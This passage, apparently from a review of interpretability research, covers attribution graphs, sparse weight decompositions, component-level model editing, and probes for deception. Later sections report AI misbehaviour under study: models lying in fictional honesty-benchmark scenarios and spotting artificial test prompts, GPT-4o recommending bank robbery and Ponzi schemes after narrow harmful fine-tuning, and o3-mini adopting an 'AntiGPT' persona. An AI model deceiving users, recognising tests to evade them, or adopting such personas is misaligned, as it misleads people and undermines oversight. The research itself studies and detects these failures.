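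They suspect that the same fault affects much of the earlier work on circuits, which rarely tested results in this way. For instance, Marks and colleagues replaced everything outside their circuits with one set of average values, only one of many possible ablations. A small circuit that passes such a test is sufficient for the output under that ablation, but the model may rely on much more than that circuit.

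Even so, the small graphs suggest that the model defaults to male pronouns unless a female signal overrides them. For "the prince lost his crown", the researchers again found six sufficient subcomponents, but those on the route from "prince" were less specific to gender. With these six alone, the model predicted "his" even when "princess" replaced "prince". A gender probe would separate the two words without revealing that male pronouns are the default.

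### What an attribution graph leaves out

In the acronym graph, the word "National" has hardly any influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by affecting where the attention heads attend. Their method can't detect this, because it copies the attention patterns from the original run. The graph shows what information moved between positions, but not why it moved. For behaviours that depend mostly on finding the right place in the text, the reason it moved may be the main thing to explain.

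Braun and colleagues include queries and keys in their graphs, but gradients can badly understate influence through attention. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens with scores of 10 and 0. The softmax gives the first token 99.995 per cent of the attention. The curve is almost flat there, so the gradient predicts that lowering the 10 to 0 would reduce the first token's share by about 0.05 percentage points. The share would actually fall to 50 per cent, because the two scores would be equal. A component that fully determines where a head attends can therefore appear in the graph with almost no influence.

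Even when every number in an attribution graph is right, nobody can compute the model's output from the graph without the model itself, as Braun and colleagues stress. The graph records the size of each influence in one run, not the function that relates one component to another. If "princess" becomes "prince", the model has to be run again to get new numbers. In the transcoder version, the connections add up exactly, but only with errors and attention patterns copied from the original run. Braun and colleagues want to replace such graphs with full computational graphs, which would require describing how subcomponents combine at the MLP neurons.

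### How much of a network can researchers describe this way?

The examples so far cover a few behaviours each. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked instead what share of a model's individual weights have a description that holds on all kinds of text. A single weight is the smallest possible connection, from one input dimension to one neuron or from one neuron to one output dimension.

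Training a weight-sparse transformer forces most of its weights to zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that the circuits for simple tasks are roughly 16 times smaller in these models than in ordinary, dense models with a similar loss.

The researchers set each sampled weight to zero in turn and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions, each a short Python function that returns true or false for a position in the text. To test a description, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the function was true. In an invented example, removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it only where the description fits leaves a rise of 0.0001, so the description recovers 90 per cent of the effect. Restoring the weight only where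 the description does not fit should recover very little. If it recovers 10 per cent, the score is the lower of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.9. A weight passes if its best description scores at least 0.75 and fits no more than half of all positions. A random description that fits 40 per cent of positions would score about 0.4.

The table gives the share of sampled nonzero MLP weights that passed. The last column counts only weights whose average score over ten new samples of text was reliably high.

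| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models, which matches neither column. The stricter figures of about 10 and 15 per cent are safer to use. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effect on the loss passed in the sparse models.

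Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The functions can test only nearby tokens, so a weight tied to meaning or to distant context would fail even if it had a simple role. One weight that helps to close quotation marks scored −0.98 when the function could test only the current token and 0.83 when it could also test the previous eight. Passing shows that someone can predict when a weight matters, but it doesn't show what the weight computes.

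Almost none of the individual weights in ordinary models have a reliable description, which is a good reason to decompose the weights first. The alternative is to train sparse models from the start, but this takes 100 to 1,000 times more computation than training dense models of similar ability, according to a figure cited by Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*.

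Their own method, published in August 2026, introduces sparse connections after training. It approximates each weight matrix W by a product AB, where A and B are mostly zeros. Each unit between A and B takes its input from a few dimensions and adds its output to a few others. To find a circuit for a task, the researchers rank the units by a gradient estimate, keep the highest-ranked and set the rest to their average values.

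They replaced one MLP matrix at a time in models up to Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion parameters. When language-modelling loss was matched to within 0.001, their circuits needed fewer nonzero connections than those from transcoders or a modified VPD to preserve the same task performance. Fitting the replacement took less than 1 per cent of the data. The original VPD did not reach a low enough loss to be included in the comparison, another sign that it is hard to tune on new models. Counting nonzero connections favours a method designed to have few of them. But exact factorisations with dense vectors needed more connections, so splitting a matrix into units is not enough to produce the saving.

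The researchers also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small at once. This gave a loss of 3.90, which fell to 3.44 after they fine-tuned the nonzero values. A sparse model with about as many nonzero weights, trained from scratch on far more data, reached 3.45. After fine-tuning, however, the units no longer come purely from the original weights.

The researchers studied the units' meanings much less. For a number-comparison task, they inspected six highly ranked units and found that four were associated with numbers, quantities or measurements. Following Braun and colleagues' analysis of attention, they also searched the weights for strongly connected query and key units, then removed one query unit. In the head they chose to show, this shifted attention sharply towards the first token and changed one attention share by 0.775. These examples are encouraging, but the study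 doesn't estimate what share of the units someone could describe, so it can't be compared with the 15 per cent figure.

### When a connection corrects a label

A component's connections can show that the label suggested by its strongest examples is wrong or incomplete. In the four-layer model, query subcomponent 308 activates strongly on verbs such as "is" and "seems", which link a subject to a description. These activations suggest the label "linking verbs", but the subcomponent usually has no causal importance in phrases such as "she is".

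A query can affect the output only through a matching key. The weights show two strong partners for subcomponent 308, one active on "it" and the other mainly on "there", so the subcomponent matters in phrases such as "it is" and "there seems". Comparing passages by causal importance had already suggested this pattern, and the connections explained it. They also ruled out labelling the query-key pair as a detector of a grammatical construction, because the pair responds even when "it" belongs to an unrelated earlier sentence.

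Incoming connections can also separate functions that a single activation value combines. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe a neuron in the sparse story model that is strongly positive on verbs of speech, such as "whispered", and strongly negative on "is" and "are". Its activations alone suggest a detector of speech verbs that "is" and "are" switch off. Among its 20 most influential input weights, the researchers found six that respond to speech verbs, seven that respond to commas and full stops, and others that lower the neuron's value on verbs of thought or on "would" and "could". In these stories, "is" and "are" often come shortly after punctuation, which the researchers think explains much of the neuron's apparent reaction to those two words. Some of the 20 descriptions didn't pass the 0.75 test, so this account is partly tentative.

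Outgoing connections help show what a component does when its label describes only the input. While tracing the prediction of "her" backwards, Braun and colleagues found a subcomponent that is important when the model is about to predict an object pronoun, a role missing from its automated label.

Connections can also mislead. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a latent that is strongly active only on newlines. Its largest positive connections come from positions in the text, and its connection from the newline token is small, so the weights seem to contradict the label. But position also affects the latent through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant sum. The label was right, and the largest direct weights were poor evidence of what activates the latent. Before changing a label because of a connection, a researcher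 should check on real text that both components are active together and that no other path cancels the effect.

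## Can a model be edited through its labelled components?

If a component has passed the earlier tests (its label holds on new text, removing the component changes the output, and its connections make sense), someone could try to change an unwanted behaviour by editing only that component. Researchers have made such edits work, mostly in small models or for simple behaviours. Compared with fine-tuning, the edits tended to do best when training examples were scarce. With more examples, fine-tuning usually matched or beat them. Prompting also still steers a chat model better than adjusting a latent does.

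### Temporary and permanent changes

Steering with an SAE is temporary. It uses the ablation formula with a large replacement value instead of zero, and the SAE has to run alongside the model to supply the latent's current value. SHIFT is also temporary, except for its optional retraining step.

A permanent edit to a subcomponent uvᵀ changes the model's weights. Multiplying the subcomponent by a number makes it stronger or weaker, replacing u changes what it adds to the output, and replacing v changes which inputs it responds to. The edited model needs no extra network, and anyone who copies the weights also gets the edit.

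Steering that adds the same vector at every position is easy to make permanent, because adding the vector to a layer's bias has the same effect. But the bias change would still act on every token, whereas a changed subcomponent acts only in proportion to v·x.

Judging an edit takes three measurements. The effect on the target is how much the behaviour changes where the researcher wants it to. Side effects are changes anywhere else, such as a higher KL divergence on unrelated text or lower accuracy on unrelated tests. Survival is whether the change holds when users reword their prompts or someone trains the model further. Researchers report survival far less often than the other two. A stronger edit usually increases both the effect and the side effects, so a fair comparison between edits has to hold one equal or plot one against the other.

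### Rewriting the emoticon subcomponent

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the VPD paper, describes an attempt to edit a four-layer model so that it finishes every emoticon as a surprised face, with "o" for the mouth, and behaves normally elsewhere. A rule that put "o" after every colon would fail, because colons have many other uses. The edit therefore had to use something inside the model that distinguishes emoticons from other text.

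They found six subcomponents in one MLP matrix of the third layer that are active on the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all elsewhere, even on the same character in other contexts. They chose one of the six, kept its v and replaced its u:

W′ = W − (u + αû)vᵀ

Here û is the unit vector in the unembedding's direction for "o", and α sets the strength. The formula replaces uvᵀ with −αûvᵀ. The minus sign is needed because v·x is negative on emoticons for this subcomponent, so the two negatives cancel and the logit of "o" rises.

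For comparison, the researchers trained LoRAs on the same matrix. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small low-rank matrix to add to them. Each training example consisted of a token on which the subcomponent was causally important and the 20 tokens on either side. Training rewarded predicting "o" after that token and penalised changes to the predictions on the other tokens.

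The researchers measured side effects by KL divergence on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon and on all text where the subcomponent is not important. A LoRA trained on 10 examples changed predictions less than the manual edit did on the nearby tokens, but more on the broader set of text. A LoRA trained on 947 examples had smaller side effects than the manual edit on both measures.

The researchers call the example "cherry picked" because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents, but they also used the first editing technique they tried. Some of the side effects may come from how the model's one remaining layer after the edit processes the new vector. The researchers think such edits are promising when correctly labelled training data are hard to obtain, or when people need to understand the edit.

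The comparison didn't test the first of these situations. The LoRAs benefited from training examples selected by the subcomponent's causal importance, so nobody had to collect and label emoticons separately. The results may also overstate how well all the methods work, because success is measured as the average probability of "o" on tokens where the subcomponent is active, and an emoticon that the subcomponent misses doesn't count as a failure. The comparison also didn't test whether the edit survives further training.

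### Removing German with one number

A researcher on the VPD project later tried a more restricted edit on the same model, rescaling subcomponents without changing their directions, to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. A ranking procedure selected 16 subcomponents, and the researcher trained only one multiplier for each. Training pushed the loss on German text towards 10.83, the loss of a uniform guess, and penalised changes on English text. The main comparison was with a LoRA that added a rank-one update to each of the 24 decomposed matrices, about 55,000 trained numbers in all.

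With very little German training text, the 16 multipliers damaged English less than the LoRA did. As the amount of German text grew, the LoRA matched them and then did less damage. Both methods also often ruined French, Spanish and Italian. The researcher had meant to protect everything except German, but mistakenly wrote a penalty that covered only English.

The labels helped to explain the damage. Of the 16 subcomponents, 14 had labels about foreign languages in general or several languages together, and only one had a label about German alone. The researcher therefore dropped the other 15 and trained a single number.

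The single multiplier reduced the model's German performance to chance after about four German training tokens, while the LoRAs needed 32. It raised the English loss by less than 0.1 and left French and Spanish almost unharmed, although nothing in the training protected those two languages. A LoRA confined to the same weight matrix still badly damaged French, Spanish and Italian, so the choice of matrix can't explain the result. The single multiplier did damage Italian, apparently because the subcomponent isn't purely German, despite its label.

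Reading the labels clearly improved this edit, although tests on other languages had already revealed the problem. The researcher acknowledges that the edit relied on more than four tokens, because finding and labelling the subcomponent had already used German text. The researcher did not compare the edit with an SAE or a steering vector, and the model is so small that its normal output is barely coherent.

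The edit may also be easy to undo. The best solution reversed the sign of the subcomponent and left every other weight unchanged, so most of what the model had learned about German is probably still there. Someone with access to the weights could restore the sign, and a little further training on German might have the same effect, though the experiment didn't test this.

### Do edits stay on target?

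One successful edit can't show whether components are generally good places to edit. In September 2026, Cao and colleagues published a more systematic measure, along with their method for jointly decomposing activations and weights. They trained a separate SAE on the output of one weight matrix and sampled some of its latents as targets. For each target, they used a gradient estimate to find the matrix components that affected it most, deleted those components from the weights and ran the model on a million tokens.

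The localisation score is the change in the target latents divided by the change in the other latents. The researchers divided each edit's score by the score for deleting the same number of random components. A ratio above 1 means the edit was more specific to its target than the random deletion. In each cell of the table, the first ratio is for a single target latent and the second is for sets of up to 50.

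| Decomposition | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint decomposition | 3.1 / 2.8 | 2.7 / 1.8 | 6.7 / 11.1 |
| Transcoder | 3.0 / 2.4 | 4.3 / 4.0 | 2.5 / 2.0 |
| VPD | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.5 / 0.4 | 0.9 / 0.8 |

VPD's subcomponents did no better than random ones, and clearly worse on Gemma-2-2B. This is consistent with the emoticon edit, for which the VPD researchers used a carefully tuned decomposition and a hand-picked subcomponent. The VPD runs in the table also scored close to chance in the odd-one-out test on the two larger models, so poor tuning may explain their results. The results still show that splitting a matrix into rank-one pieces is not enough to make it editable.

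The ratios also exaggerate the lead of the joint decomposition on Qwen-3-8B. For a single target, its localisation score before division was 0.053, compared with 0.050 for the transcoder. The ratios differ mainly because random deletions scored about 0.008 with the joint decomposition and 0.020 with the transcoder. The score of 0.053 was the highest in the experiment, so even the most localised edits changed the target latents far less than they changed the other latents.

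This test measures only the output of one matrix, not the text the model goes on to generate. A change in many other latents might be harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and even a small change might matter a great deal.

### Steering with latents, prompts and fine-tuning

Tests of SAE steering do judge the text that the model writes. In the benchmark *AxBench* (2025), a chat model receives an ordinary instruction, such as to write a poem, while a steering method pushes it towards a concept, such as baseball. A judge model then gives a score of 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall rating is the harmonic mean:

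3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give a rating of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the rating zero. A steering method therefore can't do well by making the model repeat "baseball" and ignore the instruction. In the original results, simple baselines beat SAEs, and prompting the model to include the concept worked much better than either SAEs or LoRA.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer a partial rebuttal. They suspected that poor labels had weakened the SAEs' results, so they labelled latents using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users attach tags such as "baseball" to their questions. They treated each latent as a classifier that predicts a tag when the latent is active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens, and scored its predictions against the users' tags. They dropped rare tags and latents with little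 apparent effect on the output, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

They also set the strength separately for each latent, choosing from values between 100 and 575 and checking the choice on held-out responses. The original benchmark had used one strength for all latents.

In two layers of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, steering with these latents scored well above the original SAE results, and in several cases it came close to the LoRA result from the original benchmark. Prompting still scored higher overall, but the gap was much smaller on the concept score alone, so the latents fell short mainly on fluency and on following the instruction.

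The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because the LoRA figure comes from the original benchmark's concepts, not the new tags. Prompting also scored higher with the new tags, possibly because they are simpler, and a LoRA might have too. The procedure also keeps only the 50 best matches, so it measures how well steering works for concepts that have a good latent. The dictionary may not have a good latent for the particular concept a user needs.

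The choice of latents mattered as well as the wording of the labels. Jørgensen and Hansen's selected latents steered better than random latents even when both had the old automated labels. Filtering latents by their effect on the output made only a modest difference. Latents that were active on the right posts usually also pushed the model towards the right topic.

Steering and ablation change the model in very different ways, which can explain why this result seems to conflict with Guo and colleagues' finding that a latent's activity is a poor guide to its effect. Ablation removes a latent's normal contribution, which the rest of the model may not need. Steering fixes the latent at a very high value at every position, so its direction can dominate the activation even if the model normally makes little use of it. Successful steering therefore confirms how a direction affects the later layers,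 but doesn't show that the model normally relies on that latent.

Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled *damage*" to the model and consider it better suited to research than to products. They also found that the judge gave a concept score of zero to some texts that matched the concept, so some of the ratings are wrong.

### Removing a class or a body of knowledge

Jørgensen and Hansen describe unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a model, as the negative side of steering, and cite several attempts to do it with SAEs. One strong direction is enough to add baseball to a poem. Removing what a model knows about a subject is harder in one respect, because the edit has to reach every latent that carries the knowledge, including narrow latents produced by feature splitting, as well as any part of the knowledge that lies in the reconstruction error.

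Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, tested removal in a much easier setting. He fine-tuned an image classifier on ten classes, such as churches, golf balls and petrol pumps, and trained an SAE on the activations just before the classifier's final layer. Each class turned out to have one dominant latent. To suppress a latent, Flovik multiplied each weight of the final layer by

max(0, 1 − α|c|)

where c is the latent's decoder value for the activation dimension that the weight uses. Dimensions that matter more to the latent thus lose more of their influence, and a large enough α switches them off. Replacing the minus sign with a plus strengthens the latent instead.

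Suppressing the "church" latent reduced accuracy on churches almost to zero and hardly affected the other classes. Flovik then tried ordinary steering with the same latent and an adapted version of ROME, a method designed to change single facts in language models through a rank-one weight edit. Both gave similar results. The permanent edit is more convenient because nothing extra has to run, but it was no more precise than steering, and ROME needed no SAE.

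Suppressing a latent shared between classes was more informative, because the side effects showed what the classifier relies on for each class. Suppressing a "tower" latent lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, some of which are old and column-shaped, but hardly affected accuracy on churches, which the model can also recognise by features such as stained glass. It slightly raised accuracy on chain saws. When Flovik repeated the experiments on a dataset with 100 classes, more latents were shared and suppressing a class had larger side effects.

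Near-zero accuracy is a reasonable test of forgetting for a classifier with ten possible answers. It would be too weak a test for a language model, which might fail on one form of a question but answer another, or recover the knowledge after a few steps of training. Neither Flovik's edits nor the German edit was tested by retraining, so they show that changing one well-chosen component can suppress a behaviour, but not that the underlying knowledge has been removed.

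### Editing without labels

Some methods choose what to edit by estimating how much each component contributes to a prediction, without interpreting the components. An early example is COAR (component attribution via regression), which Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) introduced in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. They switched off a random 5 per cent of the 22,720 convolutional filters (the small pattern detectors that make up the layers) in an image classifier, recorded the effect on a prediction, and repeated this 100,000 times. They then used linear regression to estimate each filter's contribution. On new random removals, the predicted and actual outputs had an average correlation of about 0.65, almost twice as high as when they estimated contributions by removing one filter at a time.

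One way to edit an image classifier is to compare each filter's contributions on a few target examples with those on reference examples. The method then sets to zero the filters that most reduced performance on the targets relative to the reference examples. Removing three filters corrected the model's prediction for one image it had mistaken for a keyboard. In a classifier of celebrity photographs, removing 26 filters raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 47 to 85 per cent, although overall accuracy fell by about 5 per cent. The second edit needed only 20 labelled examples from each group.

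Shah and colleagues also tested whether one of their edits would work on a different kind of input. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, can misclassify an object if someone writes "taxi" across the picture. They used pictures with artificially added text to choose 300 components to remove. Removing these components raised accuracy from 51 to 89 per cent on new pictures of this kind, and from 54 to 86 per cent on photographs containing real written text, which they had not used to choose the components. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not fall.

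These edits worked on components defined by the architecture, none of which had been labelled. But all five of the paper's editing tasks involved image models. For language models, Shah and colleagues showed only that COAR could predict the effects of ablations.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, edit attention heads and neurons in language models, and start from a simple direction. They collect responses with and without a desired behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request. For each attention or MLP half of a layer, they take the difference v between its average outputs in the two sets. They then change the weight matrix W of each head or neuron by

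ΔW = λ v̂k̂ᵀ, where k̂ = Wᵀv̂ / ‖Wᵀv̂‖

and v̂ is v scaled to length 1. For an input h, the component's original output along v̂ is v̂ · Wh. After the edit it is

(1 + λ / ‖Wᵀv̂‖)(v̂ · Wh)

and the output in every perpendicular direction is the same as before. The edit therefore turns up or down something that the component already does, much as the German edit rescaled an existing subcomponent.

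The strength λ depends on g, the cosine similarity between v and the component's output on its average input. If g is close to zero, the component stays as it is. Otherwise the edit strengthens components with a positive g and weakens those with a negative one. With a threshold of 0.1 and a scale factor of 10, for example, a g of 0.3 gives a λ of 2, a g of −0.3 gives −2, and a g of 0.05 gives 0. (These settings are invented.)

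The researchers compared their edits with three steering methods on refusals, truthfulness and the length of a model's reasoning. They report that, at equal performance on unrelated tasks, their edits beat the best steering method by 17.2 per cent on refusals, 9.8 per cent on truthfulness and 12.2 per cent on shortening the reasoning. One steering method did about as well as the edits on refusals in Mistral-7B, but not on the other behaviours.

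The refusal test is a demanding check of whether an edit survives rephrasing, because it adds adversarial text designed to make the model comply. The edited Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 95 per cent of harmful requests under one type of attack and 81 per cent under a stronger type. But its average accuracy on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions was 28 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for a variant of the edit that refused less often.

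Sparse edits usually did less harm than edits spread over every component. Without the pressure towards sparsity, the edited Llama-3-8B answered none of the unrelated questions correctly. In Gemma-2-2B, however, the dense edit did slightly better than the sparse one on both truthfulness and unrelated tasks.

Sun and colleagues also compared their edits with fine-tuning on the same small set of good examples. Full fine-tuning produced more refusals but often made the model refuse harmless requests too, and a rank-one LoRA did almost nothing. LoRA was much more effective in the emoticon experiment, but those LoRAs were trained on up to 947 examples with an explicit penalty for side effects. Sun and colleagues used standard training on good examples only, and they acknowledge that they had little data. Their result supports using targeted edits when data are scarce, but it doesn't show that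 such edits beat well-designed fine-tuning.

### Is the best place to edit where the behaviour is located?

In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that the best place to edit a fact in a model is not necessarily where the fact is located. For example, suppose an early layer retrieves the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and later layers carry "Paris" to the output. Removing the early layer destroys the answer, so ablation correctly identifies that layer as important. But an edit could still change the output to "London" by overwriting the answer in a later layer that never stored the fact.

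The emoticon edit has the same structure. It worked because v distinguished emoticons from other text and because û raises the score of "o". Any component with the same v at a suitable place in the model could have worked, even if it originally had no part in choosing an emoticon's mouth. The edit's success is therefore good evidence of what the subcomponent responds to, but weak evidence of what it did before the edit. An edit that only rescales a component is better evidence of its original role, as long as the change is moderate. A very large multiplier can ruin the output whatever the component's original role, by making the inputs to later layers far too large. This is probably how one of the less successful solutions in the German experiment worked.

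Shah and colleagues offer COAR as an answer to the complaint that methods for locating behaviour give little practical help with editing. COAR estimates how the output would change if certain components were set to zero, and the edit then sets those components to zero. A good estimate can therefore guide the edit without locating where information is stored, so the success of their edits is compatible with what Hase and colleagues found.

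Sun and colleagues found some evidence that the location of an edit matters. They could increase refusals and truthfulness by changing only attention heads, but changing only MLP neurons had much less effect on either behaviour. The opposite was true for shortening the model's reasoning, where the successful edits were spread over neurons in many layers. They interpret this as a sign of real structure in the model. The results suggest that the type of component matters, though only for edits like these, which can strengthen or weaken what a component already does but can't give it a new function.

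Ablation results are therefore a reasonable way to choose which components to remove or rescale, but a poorer guide to where to add new behaviour. For additions, a researcher would do better to try the edit at several places, including components that ablation ranks as unimportant, and compare the effects and side effects on held-out text.

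## When does a probe fall short, and what can components add?

To edit a behaviour, researchers first have to find it in the model. If they know what they are looking for and have reliable examples, a linear probe usually does this at least as well as labelled components. But the examples may share something besides the concept, so that the probe learns the wrong thing. The probe may also find information that the model doesn't use. Nobody will train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of. And safety researchers particularly want to detect strategic deception, but there may be no examples of it that anyone can label with confidence.

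### Lying or playing a part?

Researchers often get examples of deception by putting a model in a fictional scenario that encourages it to lie. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses one such scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty in language models. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House after an incident that nobody else knows about. When the President asks whether the documents are secure, Gemini 2.5 Pro assures him that they are, but its answer also describes the agent snapping to attention and holding the President's gaze. MASK would count this answer as dishonest, but it looks like fiction, and an author doesn't deceive the reader by writing a character who lies.

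Gemini also seems able to recognise such prompts as artificial. When asked to guess the job of the person most likely to send them, it often named AI safety researchers or machine learning engineers, but it rarely did so for real prompts from users of a software library. A probe trained to separate the MASK answers from ordinary honest ones could therefore score well just by detecting artificial prompts.

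A labelled decomposition could expose this, because a probe's score is mostly a sum of contributions fᵢ(w · dᵢ) from the latents. Someone could sort the latents by contribution and read the labels. If the latents labelled "dialogue in fiction" and "stage directions" contributed most, that would be a good reason to distrust the probe. But this works only if the SAE has separate latents for fiction and for lying, the labels are right, and the reconstruction error contributes little to the probe's score.

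Someone who suspects that a deception probe is detecting fiction can check without an SAE by writing fictional scenarios in which the character tells the truth. If the probe still flags them, it is detecting fiction. So components are most useful here to people who wouldn't otherwise have thought of that control.

### Readable but unused

A probe may detect the right concept but reveal little about why the model behaves as it does. Information is readable if a classifier can recover it from the activations, and used if changing it changes the output. Readable information may be enough for a monitor, but if the model doesn't use that information, further training could remove it without changing the behaviour.

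To compare correlation with causal effect, Guo and colleagues fitted a line to how the output varied with the activation along a latent's direction across prompts. They then moved the activation slightly along that direction and measured how much the output changed. In all four models, the change for latents with steep fitted slopes was typically less than 1 per cent of what the line predicted. They fitted each line to at most 11 prompts, so the slopes are noisy, but noise is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

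In *Decodability is Not Causality* (September 2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues broke a probe into latents to see which of them the model uses. They gave the chat version of Gemma 2 9B statements about cities, inventors, chemical elements and other topics, and told it to answer incorrectly with "True" or "False". Their probe was a direction in layer 20 that separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

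They ranked the 16,384 latents of an SAE by |w · dᵢ|, which measures how closely a latent's direction lines up with the probe. They then ranked them again by the gradient, which measures how steeply the model's preference for "True" over "False" changes with the latent's value. Only 2 latents appeared in the top 16 of both rankings, and 22 appeared in the top 200 of both. Chance would give about 2 in the top 200, so the rankings are only weakly related.

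The researchers then removed different sets of 16 latents and counted how often the model's answer changed.

| Latents removed | Answers that changed | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

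Removing the latents closest to the probe's direction changed the probe's score over three times as much as removing those high in both rankings, but changed only half as many of the model's answers. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the ablations hadn't simply broken it. So a probe's weights alone are a poor guide to which latents the model uses. The contrast was weaker on statements the researchers hadn't used to make the rankings. There, removing 28 latents high in both rankings changed 12.2 per cent of answers, while removing 28 that ranked high only for the probe changed 8.5 per cent.

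The first row of the table complicates the distinction between readable and used. The latents in that row were chosen by how much they contributed to the probe's score, which depends on how active they are as well as on their direction. Removing them changed the most answers and shifted the probe's score the most. A latent can line up perfectly with a probe and contribute almost nothing because it is rarely active, so much of the mismatch comes from ranking latents by direction alone. The gradient ranking has a similar flaw. Guo and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the latent's value, which may be why gradients worked better for them.

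Removing the whole probe direction changed 18.1 per cent of answers, about as many as removing the best set of 16 latents. Removing the direction was therefore enough to show, without an SAE, that the model used the information. The SAE added detail by showing that the 16 latents high in both rankings accounted for two thirds of the effect. Removing larger sets of such latents changed more answers than removing the direction did, up to 31 per cent with 96 latents.

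The experiment provides weaker evidence about deception than its set-up suggests. Before any ablation, the model answered "True" to 710 of 800 test statements, and 40 per cent of its answers were correct. If it had followed the instruction perfectly, every answer would have been wrong. Removing the latents high in both rankings changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell to 33 per cent. These latents seem to push the model towards saying "True" rather than towards lying. The main results are also limited to one layer of one model, with one SAE.

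### Concepts that nobody thought to look for

Probes and ablations of a direction both start from a concept that someone has already named. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this explains much of the disagreement about SAEs. In the large comparisons where SAEs did worse than other methods, the researchers chose the concept in advance, for example when they tried to detect basketball players or make a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. SAEs have done better when the task was to discover the concept.

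Movva and colleagues, for example, studied why some news headlines attract more readers than others. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the latents that best predicted engagement and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly, using topic models or skipping the SAE, and raters found the hypotheses more helpful. In another study, researchers applied SAEs to people's ratings of chatbot answers and found that people often preferred toxic answers.

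Peng and colleagues also explain why an unreliable latent does less damage in this kind of work. A "protest" latent that is active on only 60 per cent of headlines about protests would be a poor detector, but researchers could still use it to form a hypothesis about protests. They could then mark every headline for whether it mentions a protest and test the hypothesis without the latent.

This is a good argument for using SAEs to generate ideas, but it isn't an independent assessment, because Movva was involved in the headline study. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some people consider work on known concepts more important, and they don't rule out SAEs becoming competitive there.

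The researchers in the headline study used engagement figures to choose which latents to look at. A search for dangerous behaviour may have no such measured outcome, and an investigator with a dictionary of two million latents would then need another way to decide which labels to read.

### The personas behind emergent misalignment

One way is to compare a model before and after training. Researchers at OpenAI did this to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general. In one example, they trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

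In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause using an SAE with 2.1 million latents. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after the harmful training and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents and kept the ten that made it behave worst without making it incoherent.

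The strongest of the ten is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and on jailbreaks that tell a model to adopt a persona. The researchers labelled it "toxic persona". Several of the others concern sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. Steering towards the toxic persona made the original GPT-4o malicious, and steering away from it suppressed the misalignment in the retrained models. This suggests that a model which has learned to imitate many kinds of character can reduce its training loss on bad car advice by becoming more like a character who gives bad advice and also behaves badly in other ways. That explanation wouldn't be obvious from the training data.

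The researchers could have learned some of this without an SAE. They already knew about the misbehaviour from questioning the models. Reading the training data would have revealed the bad advice, but not why its effects spread so far. Questioning a different model would have come closer to explaining that. When the researchers rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for bad answers, it sometimes wrote in its chain of thought (the reasoning it produces before answering) that it was adopting a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT" persona.

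A plain direction can also control the behaviour. Wang and colleagues describe work by Soligo and colleagues, who subtracted a model's average activation on good answers from its average on bad ones. Adding this vector made a normal model misaligned, and removing it from several different misaligned models made them better behaved. Computing the vector requires examples of the bad behaviour, and the vector comes without a label. Wang and colleagues say that SAEs helped them progress faster than simpler methods did, but they don't report measurements comparing the two.

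They also ranked the latents using only the training data, without the 44 test prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcastic ones were still among the top 100. An investigator could read 100 labels in an afternoon and might well notice these four. But they still needed a test for the misbehaviour when they then steered each latent to see whether it was a cause.

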